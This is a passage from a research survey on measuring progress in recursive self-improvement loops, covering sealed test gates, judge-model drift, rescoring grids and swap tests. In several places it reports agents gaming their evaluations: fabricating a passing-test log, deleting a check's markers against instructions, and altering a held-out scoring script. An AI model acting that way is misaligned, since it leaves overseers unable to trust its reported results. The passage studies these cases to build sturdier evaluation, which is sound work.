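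The table gives the final Breakout score, averaged over three runs. One model ran out of time with its own-test gate.

| Model | No protection | Stricter tests | Trivial baseline | Own-test gate | SEAL | Scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
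| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 7.9 | – | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

SEAL did better than no protection for all six models. Requiring stricter tests or a win over a trivial baseline did worse than no protection for four of them. Neither rule checks whether the new policy is as good as the one it replaces, and an agent can write harder tests that still have little to do with the real game.

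Guo and colleagues also conclude that keeping the scores secret matters, because revealing them never helped, but the evidence is weak. The largest difference was with Doubao, where the best and worst of SEAL's three runs were about 52 points apart. Withholding scores also did little harm in Park and Choi's web-page experiment. An agent that learned only whether the gate had accepted its change ended with 110.0 sign-ups, and one that also saw the scores ended with 113.0.

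It is less clear how much of SEAL's benefit comes from the hidden test. The conditions in the table didn't all have the same number of proposals, so the researchers ran a smaller comparison in which they did. Averaged over four models, the final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the own-test gate and 15.4 with SEAL. The agents' own tests, combined with reverting to the previous version after each rejection, thus achieved about four fifths of SEAL's improvement over no protection. Part of the benefit may come simply from rejecting many changes, which protects an early success regardless of which ones the gate rejects. A gate that rejected proposals at random, as often as SEAL does, would be a useful control.

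SEAL generally helped in other games as well. In 12 comparisons across Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Space Invaders, it raised the final score in nine, tied in two and lowered it slightly in one. GPT-5.5's score at Space Invaders rose from 272 to 640. Both ties were at Pong, where the agents lost every point with or without the gate, which can only keep a good policy once an agent has found one.

The hidden test is also a limited sample that the loop uses repeatedly. To allow for this, Sun and colleagues' REUSE method makes its threshold stricter during a run. SEAL has no such correction, so it offers no guarantee. In one long run, SEAL accepted a policy that raised the hidden test score from 12.7 to 14.2, while performance in the final evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It rejected all 19 proposals after that, which at least prevented further losses.

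### A limit on evidence the agent can see

Could a cleverer gate manage without the hidden test, by making better use of what the agent already sees? Guo and colleagues give a bound on how well any such gate can do. Let α be the chance that it rejects a harmless change and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Let P₊ be the probability distribution of everything the agent can see when a change is harmless, and P₋ the distribution when it is harmful. Then

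α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if harmless and harmful changes look exactly alike in the evidence, and 1 if we can always tell them apart from the evidence.

Suppose the only visible evidence is whether the agent's tests pass, and that harmless changes pass 95% of the time and harmful ones 85%. The distance is then 0.10, so the rate of rejecting harmless changes and the rate of accepting harmful ones must add up to at least 90%. A gate that accepts every change that passes reaches this minimum, since it rejects 5% of harmless changes and accepts 85% of harmful ones. A gate that rejects everything has a total of 100%, because it rejects every harmless change. Under any rule, at least one of the two error rates is 45% or higher.

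If we then add a sealed test that passes 95% of harmless changes and only 20% of harmful ones, a gate that follows it will wrongly reject 5% of harmless changes and wrongly accept 20% of harmful ones. The improvement comes from better evidence rather than a better interpretation of the old evidence.

The inequality is a standard fact about telling two distributions apart, and it applies equally to outside evidence. A sealed test that harmful changes pass almost as often as harmless ones would be no more useful than the agent's own tests. Good self-written tests can bring the distance close to 1, where the bound rules out almost nothing, so the bound doesn't show that self-written tests are always poor. Control over the tests matters because it lets the agent change the distance. If the agent writes tests that any version would pass, they can't distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones.

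### Gaming and honest mismeasurement

An agent can get a false score without cheating or even writing its own tests. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, describes a loop in which coding agents worked for 123 rounds to improve a simulated kitchen robot. The agents could rewrite the robot's skills and install new vision models, but only humans could change the evaluator. The task was to put two condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. The agents' changes kept passing the tests, but the robot never completed the task.

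One measure was wrong because it treated an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the robot's arm. The agents learned to park the robot at the edge of that range, within a millimetre in hundreds of recorded cases, and the arm then couldn't grasp the object. Wang does not regard this as reward hacking in the adversarial sense, because the agents met the evaluator's criterion and the criterion was wrong. Some apparent successes were luck. In an easier task, which required the robot to place an object in the sink, most successes came when the robot dropped the object during another part of the program and it happened to fall in.

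Other changes were real improvements that made no difference to the result. The fridge task has about 15 steps, and improving one step helps only if the robot reaches it and then completes the rest. Suppose the robot reaches the grasping step in 10% of attempts and finishes the task after 20% of successful grasps. Raising the grasping success rate by 30 percentage points then raises the success rate of the whole task by 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. One grasping change won repeated comparisons on new scenes, but the next five rounds produced no completed tasks. The report covers one long run without a control, so it doesn't show how much each of these problems limited progress.

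A side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to deliberate gaming. Its agents sometimes made up the results of tools they had never run. Sakana AI describes one that invented a log of passing tests and later treated it as proof that its code worked. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds, scoring each agent from 0 to 2 with a check that the agents couldn't read. One agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. This was the agent mentioned earlier that deleted the check's markers against its instructions, and a loop that simply kept the highest scorer would have chosen it.

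The researchers caught this because they had a record of every edit. They also found that such behaviour was more common when the agents could read the check. Hiding the check helped but wasn't enough, because its evidence came from code that the agents could edit.

Even here, intent is hard to establish. The comments in the offending edit describe it as a change to a more structured log format, which could be an attempt to hide its purpose or a sincere but careless cleanup.

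It is usually easier to establish what a change acted on than what the agent intended. The robot's agents changed how the robot behaved, and the evaluator misjudged the behaviour, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent changed the evidence that the evaluator received. Keeping logs and tests out of the agent's reach would have prevented the second problem, but it would have left the robot parking in the wrong place, because those agents already had no access to the evaluator. Fixing that problem required someone to notice that "reachable" objects were out of reach. The higher score does not count as improvement in either case, whatever the agent intended.

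### Where self-written tests are still useful

An agent's own checks work best when success is visible in what it made. Park and Choi included a second task with five explicit requirements, such as a form with exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge that had kept many harmful changes in the first task made no mistakes on this one. The agent's unchecked claims were still unreliable. Half the changes accepted based on those claims brought no improvement, so a visible requirement helps only if something compares the work with it.

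The order in which a judge works can also matter. Zhou first told the judge to recompute each answer and reject it when uncertain, but it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. The same model could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so seeing the proposed answer had evidently swayed its judgement.

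This method requires a judge that can solve the task and an answer that is easy to compare. In a coding experiment where each judge picked from 16 candidate programs, having the judge write its own solution first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for a model with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for a model with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. In the mathematics experiment, using the stricter judge as the training reward kept false acceptances near zero, which prevented a false gain, but accuracy stayed about the same.

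Self-written benchmarks can also help an agent choose what to try next. Srivastava and colleagues followed 24 optimisation steps. The self-grade and the held-out score both changed in 11 of them, and moved in the same direction in 10 of those 11. In six other steps, the self-grade rose while the held-out score stayed the same. Such a benchmark is good enough for choosing which versions to audit, but its scores shouldn't be reported as the size of the gain.

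An agent's explanations can be useful even when its scores are not. The people running Wang's robot loop made 113 repairs to the evaluator, the tests and the other parts the agents couldn't change, about two for every agent change that the loop accepted. Several of these repairs began when an agent declined to edit a skill and explained why the fault was elsewhere.

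## Measuring progress while the evaluator changes

Repairs like those to Wang's robot tests can make an evaluator more accurate, but they interrupt the record of progress because the scores before and after come from different tests. The same happens when an agent rewrites its own rubric. In 14 of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed external reference for the changes.

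The evaluator can change even when a loop keeps its rubric fixed, because companies often replace the models that act as judges. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, points out that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. A pass mark chosen for one version may not suit the next.

### Why judge versions do not share a scale

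A newer version of a judge model can be more lenient than the older one, though many developers assume it will be stricter. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was slightly stricter than Gemma 3, though chance could explain the difference. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were specific to each one.

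The replacements also changed which proposals ranked highest. Between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different under the new judge. Some of this turnover is noise, since a judge that scores the same proposals twice also changes some of its choices. Beyond that noise, the change of version added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Zhang and Yang explain these results with a simple model of a judge:

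score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is a list of the judge's assessments of an item on criteria such as soundness and novelty, w holds the weight of each criterion, b is an offset and g turns the total into a score. A new version can differ in three ways:

- If only b changes, every item moves by the same amount before g is applied, and the order stays the same. Zhang and Yang call this a change of origin. Recalibrating the old scores is enough.
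- If w changes, some items swap places. Suppose report A rates 8 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and report B rates 6 and 7. A judge that gives accuracy 80% of the weight scores them 7.2 and 6.2. One that gives it 40% scores them 5.6 and 6.6. Adding a constant to the old scores can't reproduce this reversal, so someone has to rescore the items.
- If g flattens, different items receive the same score, as with Mistral. This is a loss of resolution, and the new judge shouldn't be used for that task.

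An average can't distinguish these cases. Gemma's average barely moved, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on weak proposals and 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. An agent whose proposals went from weak to strong would therefore appear to gain about 1.2 standard deviations more under the new version than under the old one.

### The rescoring grid

If a loop saves its earlier agents or their outputs, researchers can separate a change in the agent from a change in the judge. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) recommend scoring the same saved version with different judges to reveal evaluator drift, and scoring different versions with the same judge to measure the change in the system.

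Suppose a loop reports that its score rose from 60 to 75 while its judge was also changing. The researchers rescore both versions of the agent with both versions of the judge:

| | Old agent | New agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| New judge | 72 | 75 | 3 |

The reported gain of 15 points is the difference between the top left and bottom right cells. Under either judge, the new agent scores 3 points higher than the old one. The other 12 points come from the change of judge, because the new judge scores each agent 12 points higher than the old judge did.

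The gain can differ between rows. If the new judge gave the new agent 80, that judge's row would show a gain of 8. The total rise of 20 could then be 3 points from the agent and 17 from the judge if we count the agent's change first, or 8 from the agent and 12 from the judge if we count the judge's change first. Averaging the two gains would produce a single figure, but it wouldn't explain why they differ.

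The scoring should be repeated first, since the difference may be noise. If the difference persists, the next step depends on which of the three kinds of change occurred. Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 judge scores on cases of known quality. If more than half of a judge's scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good cases from flawed ones, its row should be ignored. If the two judges' rankings differ from each other more than each judge's rankings differ between repeated scorings, the judges are probably rewarding different qualities. Otherwise, calibration may bring the rows into agreement.

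The hardest case is when the two judges rank the agents differently. The extra 5 points from the new judge might reflect a real improvement in clarity that the old judge missed, or a bias toward polished prose. To find out, people would have to grade a sample of outputs from both agents and see which judge's scores are closer to theirs. If nobody can do that, the researchers should report the gain under each judge, and claim an improvement only if both gains are positive. They should also say which judge guided the later rounds, because the loop will have favoured agents that score well with that judge.

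Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for their check after seeing some of their data, so its success on the original models is weak evidence. They then applied it unchanged to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check identified GPT-5.5 as a stricter judge that needed calibration, and a larger sample confirmed this. With calibration, the share of proposals that the two versions scored on opposite sides of the pass mark fell from 33% to 19%, but the scores still weren't interchangeable.

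### Detecting a silent change

Researchers will only fill in the grid if they know that the judge has changed, but a company may update a model without announcing it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) detects such changes with an anchor, a fixed set of cases with objective or human labels. The current judge regularly rescores these cases, and a statistical test tracks the gap between its scores and the labels. The cases and labels never change, so apart from chance, only a change in the judge can move the gap.

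In one experiment, Li replaced one Gemini judge with a slightly more lenient one. With 200 anchor cases and one rescored after every five ordinary items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchor cases and one rescored after every twenty items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li made the judge artificially harsher, the method with the smaller anchor set was too slow to detect the change, and it attributed the lower scores to the product being judged in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score, a common alternative, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

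Li designed the method for companies that monitor a product, but a self-improvement loop could use it too, as long as the agent can't edit the anchor or train its judge on it. The method also assumes the human labels are still right. If people's idea of a good answer has changed, it will compare the judge with an outdated standard.

### When the audit shares the judge's bias

Both judges in the grid scored the agent 3 points higher, but they could both be wrong. If both overrate confident writing and the agent now writes more confidently, both rows will contain the same false gain. An audit with new tasks has the same weakness if its grader shares a bias with the judge that guided the loop.

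Chen and colleagues work out the size of the error. Let u be an agent's true score and b the amount by which the development judge's bias inflates it. The audit's grader shares a fraction λ of that bias. Leaving out random errors that average to zero,

development score = u + b

audit score = u + λb

Subtracting the first agent's scores from the last agent's gives

development gain = true gain + growth in b

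audited gain = true gain + λ × growth in b

The audit is therefore wrong by λ times the growth in the bias. A constant bias causes no error, because a judge that overrates every version by 10 points still measures the gain correctly. The bias grows as the loop selects outputs that its judge overrates. If λ is positive, each accepted change raises the bias by at least δ, and no other change lowers it, then the audit overstates the gain by at least λδ for every accepted change.

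Suppose the development score rises by 20 points, of which 5 are real and 15 are growth in bias. If λ is 0.4, the audit measures a gain of 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 11 points. That is closer to the real gain than 20, but still more than twice as large.

Someone who sees only the 20 and the 11 can't recover the real gain of 5, because the same two figures would result from a real gain of 11 and an audit with no shared bias, or from a real gain of 2 and a λ of 0.5. Estimating λ requires a third measurement whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest running code to check the claimed property, using an expert panel whose members' agreement has been measured, or a fixed set of labelled cases. Here, a reliable measurement of the real gain would give λ = (11 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 0.4.

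The derivation assumes that all the scores are on the same scale, or that a linear conversion can put them on one. This is a strong assumption for model judges, as Zhang and Yang's results show. The equation is more useful for seeing how an audit can go wrong than for correcting a published figure.

### Judges from other model families

Using a judge from a different company may not make λ small. Different models learn from similar data and go through similar training, so they can make the same mistakes. In Zhou's study, described in the previous section, judges from other families also accepted many of the convincing wrong answers.

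Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Ten such judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, according to the usual formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the researchers ignored the shared errors.

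*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure for nine judges from seven model families, which together did not meaningfully outperform the best single judge. Using a different type of judge doesn't guarantee independence either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of judge and found that the two types made correlated errors.

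*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an LLM judge tends to mark a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same wrong answer. As a result, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself.

These correlations describe mistakes on a fixed set of outputs, so they don't estimate λ, which concerns a bias that grows as a loop optimises against its judge. Two judges could share many old mistakes but not the weakness that a loop finds, or share that weakness but few old mistakes. A judge from the same family may also share less of the bias if it has a different prompt. The evidence is still strong enough that researchers shouldn't assume λ is zero just because the models have different names.

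### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) change the evaluator on purpose. They argue that a fixed evaluator limits self-improvement where no benchmark exists or where agents have already mastered the benchmark. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do.

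Each entry in the system's archive is a workspace that contains task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent that edits them all. For example, one workspace may hold a program that writes scientific papers and another that reviews them. The search works as follows:

1. The system divides the run into epochs. At the start of each one it freezes an evaluator, which grades every task agent until the epoch ends, so scores within an epoch are comparable.
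2. During the epoch, the meta-agents produce edited workspaces, some with new evaluators. The system tests these challengers on an anchor. For paper reviewers, this consists of papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
3. At the end of the epoch, the evaluator with the best anchor result takes over, and the current one stays if there is a tie. The system compares cautious estimates of accuracy, so that a challenger can't win with a few lucky answers. With s right and f wrong, the estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + f) distribution. An evaluator with 8 right out of 10 gets 0.53, and one with 75 right out of 100 gets 0.67.
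4. If the evaluator changes, the system erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps results that didn't, such as those from running code, and it keeps the agents' outputs. The new evaluator grades these saved outputs only when the search returns to the agents that made them, which saves money.
5. In some runs, the outputs that the old evaluator had accepted become an adversarial pool. Later challengers earn credit for rejecting them.

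Erasing the old scores when the evaluator is replaced stops the search from mixing scores from two different evaluators. When the researchers turned erasure off, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, because the old scores still dominated. The agents' outputs are kept, so researchers could also grade them with both evaluators afterwards and have a score for every agent from each.

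The adversarial pool changes what it means to be a better evaluator. With a pool, a challenger's score is

Q = p₊/2 + p₋/4 + r/4

where p₊ and p₋ are its accuracy on anchor cases that people accepted and rejected, and r is the share of the pool that it rejects. Suppose reviewer A is right about 90% of the accepted papers and 80% of the rejected ones, but rejects only 20% of the pool. Its score is 0.45 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.70. Reviewer B manages 80% on all three and scores 0.80, so B takes over despite being less accurate on the human-labelled papers.

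### Results with an objective test

The clearest results come from programming, where the benchmark's own tests score the final agents and stay the same throughout. The baseline is a version of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by how well their descendants score and keeps its evaluator fixed. On DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks, the Red Queen coder solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the baseline's coder.

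The difference is two tasks out of only 28 held-out tasks. On Polyglot, which had 166 tasks, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks, although the Red Queen system used fewer search tokens. Both results favour the new method, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance.

It is also unclear how much the changing reviewer contributed on DeepSWE. The search produced its winning coder after three reviewer replacements. Iacob and colleagues later compared the reviewers' decisions with the test results and found that all but the last reviewer had accepted at least 80% of the patches that failed the tests. The last one accepted 21%, but the winning coder already existed when it took over. The reviewer may have helped in another way, since 83% of the accepted code edits affected code that the coder and reviewer shared, so work intended to improve one could have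 improved the other.

The same comparison shows a limit of anchors. The early reviewers were selected for scoring higher on the anchor, a set of patches written by other models. This improvement carried over poorly to the patches that the search produced.

### Writers and provers without an anchor

For papers and proofs, only the evaluators have an anchor. People have accepted or rejected the papers in the anchor, but nobody has graded the papers that the system writes. Chen and colleagues note that an anchor makes successive evaluators comparable, but not the outputs they grade. A writer that pleases 60% of reviewers in one epoch and 50% in the next may have improved if the later reviewers were stricter.

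Iacob and colleagues therefore scored the finished writers with a fixed panel of four AI reviewers. Each writer produced 100 papers, and the table gives the share that each reviewer accepted.

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Published *Hyperagents* reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 31% |
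| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

The Red Queen writer used about five times as many search tokens as the baseline, but another version with a similar budget still reached 38.8%. The advantage also remains when the system's own reviewer is excluded, with averages of 25.7% and 43.7%. This is good evidence that the new papers appeal more to AI reviewers in general.

It is unclear whether the papers are better. The reviewers' acceptance rates for the same set of papers ranged from 5% to 86%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. All four reviewers are language models, which may share a bias toward certain kinds of writing, and no human reviewer read any of the papers.

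The adversarial pool was meant to correct one such bias. The baseline's reviewer had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The reviewer chosen with the pool accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the AI-written ones, which Iacob and colleagues describe as equally stringent. But equal acceptance rates are only fair if the two sets of papers are equally good, and nobody has established that. The pool counts everything the old reviewer accepted as a rejection, although some of it may have deserved acceptance. The new reviewer agreed with 80% of the human decisions on held-out papers, compared with 88% for the baseline's.

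The proof results show more directly how a system's own judge can affect a comparison. Three graders scored proofs of 20 Olympiad problems on a scale from 0 to 7. The Red Queen prover averaged 4.33, compared with 4.07 for a pipeline designed by people and 3.73 for the baseline's prover. One grader had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover. Without that grader's scores, the Red Queen prover averaged 4.03, slightly below the human-designed pipeline's 4.08 but still above the baseline's 3.60. With only 20 problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

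The system's own grader gave full marks to 60% of the Red Queen proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40% and 45%. All three gave full marks to 55% of the proofs from the human-designed pipeline. We would expect this pattern if the prover had learned to satisfy its own grader. But the co-evolved grader agreed with human marks more often than the other graders that Iacob and colleagues tested, so it may instead have been right about proofs that the others marked too low. Human marks for these proofs would settle the question.

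### Whether a fixed anchor sets a ceiling

An evaluator can't score more than 100% on its anchor. If the anchor has 100 equally weighted cases and the system scores every evaluator on all of them, each replacement has to get at least one more case right than the evaluator it replaces, so there can be at most 100 replacements. Once an evaluator gets every case right, the anchor can't detect further improvement.

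Wrong labels lower the highest score that reflects good judgement. If 10 of the 100 labels are mistakes, an evaluator with perfect judgement scores 90, and one that has learned to reproduce the mistakes scores 100 and replaces it.

Iacob and colleagues accept that the anchor limits what their evaluators can achieve. A weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them accurate but "confines them to its own decision boundary". They say gains beyond this limit have to come from additional objectives, such as the adversarial pool.

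This keeps the search moving, but it doesn't solve the measurement problem. The pool can change an evaluator in ways the anchor never would have, as it did with the stricter paper reviewer. The anchor then can't be used to confirm that the changed evaluator is better, because the change concerns outputs unlike any the anchor contains. The pool also changes after each replacement, so values of Q from different epochs aren't directly comparable.

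The limit applies to the evaluator's measured accuracy, not necessarily to the agent's ability. A grader that reliably recognises a complete proof can keep measuring provers as they solve harder problems, as long as it stays accurate on those problems. Keeping the evaluator fixed can impose a stricter limit. When Iacob and colleagues used one paper reviewer for a whole run, it eventually accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its score could no longer measure further progress.

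A more direct way to raise the ceiling is to add newly labelled cases, including outputs from the latest agents. Gong and colleagues similarly point out that fixed references support comparisons over time but miss new kinds of failure. They recommend keeping the old references and rescoring saved versions whenever the evaluation changes. For an anchor, this means reporting accuracy on the old and new cases separately. If an evaluator scores 95% on the old cases and 70% on the new ones, a combined figure would look like a decline even though the anchor has become harder. People also have to keep labelling new work, which becomes more difficult as the agents approach the limits of what those people can judge.

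## Testing whether the improvement procedure itself gets better

Fresh labels and a good anchor can show that an agent has become better at its tasks, but separate tests are needed to show whether the improver has become better at improving agents. A fixed improver can produce better agents for a while, but it will probably run out of useful changes to propose. If each new agent is also a better improver, the gains might continue for longer or even speed up, which is the distinctive promise of recursive self-improvement.

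### Five claims and the evidence for each

Chen and colleagues separate the claim that a loop produced a better agent from four claims about the loop itself.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The final agent is better | A gain over the starting agent on tasks the loop never used, with an independent grader and equal computing per task | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
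| Gains accumulate | Audits of successive versions on the same tasks | Development scores for each round, or one audit at the end |
| Gains repeat | Two or more full runs from the same start, each with an audit | Repeated tests of one finished agent |
| The improver is better | A swap test | A better final agent, or an improver that can edit itself |
| Improver gains compound | A series of swap tests in which the later improver's advantage grows, with the total cost | Development scores that rise faster and faster |

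A loop can satisfy some of these claims without the others. If three runs each finish 15 points above their starting agent but make the whole gain in the first round, the gains repeat across runs but don't accumulate within them. An improver that never changes can satisfy the first three claims, and many useful systems have a fixed improver. Scores can also stall because the agent has nearly mastered its tasks, even while the improver is getting better.

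Gains fail to accumulate or repeat in enough cases to matter. Chen and colleagues cite DataFoundry, a system that prepares training data. It did best after two rounds, and its score on finance tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. In tests of MedForge-RSI, which detects faked medical images, configurations were fixed in advance, and the best result from a single run often failed to recur with other random seeds. Two successful runs are better evidence than one, but a loop that works only half the time would still succeed twice in a row in a quarter of cases.

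### Why one run cannot show a better improver

The agent's gain in each round doesn't isolate the quality of the improver, because the improver and the system it works on (everything except the improver) change together. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an early improver works on system A and a later improver works on system B, and both systems initially score zero. The early improver gains 0.1 on average and the later one gains 0.8.

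| | Early improver | Later improver |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | not observed |
| System B | not observed | 0.8 |

In the example, any improver would gain 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B, so the improver hasn't become better. B is easier to improve, perhaps because a single bug spoils every answer, while A lacks the tools to solve the tasks. But the results would be the same if the later improver could gain 0.8 from either system and the early one only 0.1. The run can't distinguish these explanations because it never tests the early improver on B or the later one on A. Comparing systems with equal scores doesn't help, because A and B already have equal scores.

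To put this more generally, let g(s, I) be the average audited gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. The later improver is better at s if

g(s, later improver) − g(s, earlier improver) > 0

Chen and colleagues prove that a run can't reveal this difference if the state of the system fully determines which improver works on it. They construct an imaginary loop in which the choice of improver has no effect, because any improver applied to a system produces what that system's usual improver would have produced in the real loop. The two loops behave identically for every pairing of system and improver that occurs in a run, so they produce the same records. The loops differ only in what would happen if someone swapped the improvers, so more runs of the same kind can't settle the question.

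Observed gains can mislead in either direction. They may shrink as an agent's score approaches 100% even though its improver is getting better, and they may grow when a fixed improver happens to reach a system that is easy to improve.

The proof describes an extreme case. In a real loop, random edits could sometimes give the same system two different improvers, which would provide some of the missing information. But a loop that changes its improver only through its own accepted edits comes close to the extreme case. The proof also assumes that researchers can separate the improver from the rest of the system, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine, one coding agent both solves tasks and makes the edits. Researchers could still fill in an empty cell by asking a later agent to edit the first agent's code.

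### How to run a swap test

A swap test runs an earlier and a later improver from the same start with the same budget. It has six steps:

1. The researchers save both improvers and freeze them, so that neither changes during the test.
2. They choose one or more starting systems before seeing any results. With one starting system, the result applies only to that system. With several, they can estimate an average.
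3. They give both improvers identical copies of each starting system, including its code, memory and stored solutions.
4. They give both improvers the same budget and state what they have matched. Two improvers may each make 50 proposals while one uses far more computing on each.
5. They run each improver several times, because a single run may be lucky.
6. They audit the resulting systems on tasks that neither improver has used, and compare the average gains.

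Step 3 is easy to get wrong. Chen and colleagues rejected two comparisons that coders had initially accepted as swap tests. In SwarmRSI, a system of scientific agents, the experienced agents brought parts of earlier solutions to the new tasks. In the original transfer experiment in *Hyperagents*, the later improver came with the task-solving agent that had evolved alongside it. In both cases, the extra material could have caused a larger gain.

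The choice of starting system also affects what the test can detect. An early system with many obvious faults may let both improvers make large gains, while a late one may leave little for either to fix. A better improver might have an advantage on only one. Testing both improvers on both systems would show whether the advantage depends on how many obvious faults remain.

### The swap tests so far

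Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2024) ran an early swap test on STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. STOP's improver is a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of a solution and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers gave the improver its own code as the solution to improve and kept the language model fixed.

"Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP): Recursively Self-Improving Code Generation" tested the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks, with the same initial solutions and the same limits on calls to the model and the scoring function. Self-improvement helped with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. These models are old, so the result is a poor guide to what current ones can do. It still shows that an improver can rewrite itself without getting better, and that a positive result with one model may not hold for another.

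The clearest positive result comes from MetaRSI, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*. MetaRSI can generate training data, edit the harness or train the model's weights. One policy decides which of these to do next, and a higher-level policy revises the first after each "term", a complete round of improvement with a fixed budget. The main experiments used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for every role in its own improvement loop. The system could not edit the test tasks.

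For the swap test, the researchers made two copies of the system produced by the first term. The original improver worked on one copy and the revised improver on the other, under the same budget. The original added 4.9 points and the revised one added 7.2, almost 50% more. As a general rule, the researchers averaged every reported number over five runs, which makes a lucky result less likely. They account separately for the resources used to revise the improver, so the test does not establish whether the revision was worth those resources.

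Tan and colleagues also followed both approaches for five terms. The total gain was 26.2 points with revisions to the improver and 20.7 without them, and the gap widened in every term. The two runs were soon working on different systems, so the later terms were no longer swap tests, and the widening gap does not establish compounding. The gain per term also shrank in both runs, although revising the improver slowed the decline.

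AIDE² applies the same idea to AI research agents. An inner agent does the research, and an outer agent improves the inner one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) proposes an "ignition test", in which a newly discovered agent gets the outer role only if it drives improvement better than the agent that discovered it.

After 50 steps of the outer loop, the best agent was AIDE₄₇. The researchers started six new 50-step runs, all with AIDE₄₇ as the inner agent. The outer agent was also AIDE₄₇ in three runs and the original human-designed agent in the other three. Chen and colleagues report final scores of 0.780 and 0.782 for the two groups, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

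The test is well designed but has too few runs. If the two outer agents were equally good, all three runs of a given agent would still beat all three runs of the other in one experiment out of 20, so even that result would have been only moderately strong evidence of a difference. The similar scores don't establish that the agents are equally good, because three runs could easily miss a small difference. The starting point may have left little room for improvement, since AIDE₄₇ was already the product of a long search. Chen and colleagues also report that an evolved agent in this project altered a held-out scoring script, which compromised that audit.

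Two further swap tests favoured the later improver. In *Sivia* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the initial and learned versions of an updater revised the same drawing skill. In the MASS system (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), two generations of a model optimised workflows for the same tasks. The MASS result is less convincing because one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Scores from model judges rose, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests were slightly lower, at 35.2 against 37.5 and 61.1 against 62.6.

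### Evolving and fixed improvers

A more common experiment is to run the whole loop twice from the same starting point, once with an improver that can change and once with a fixed one. The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* studies both include the fixed-improver run as a control.

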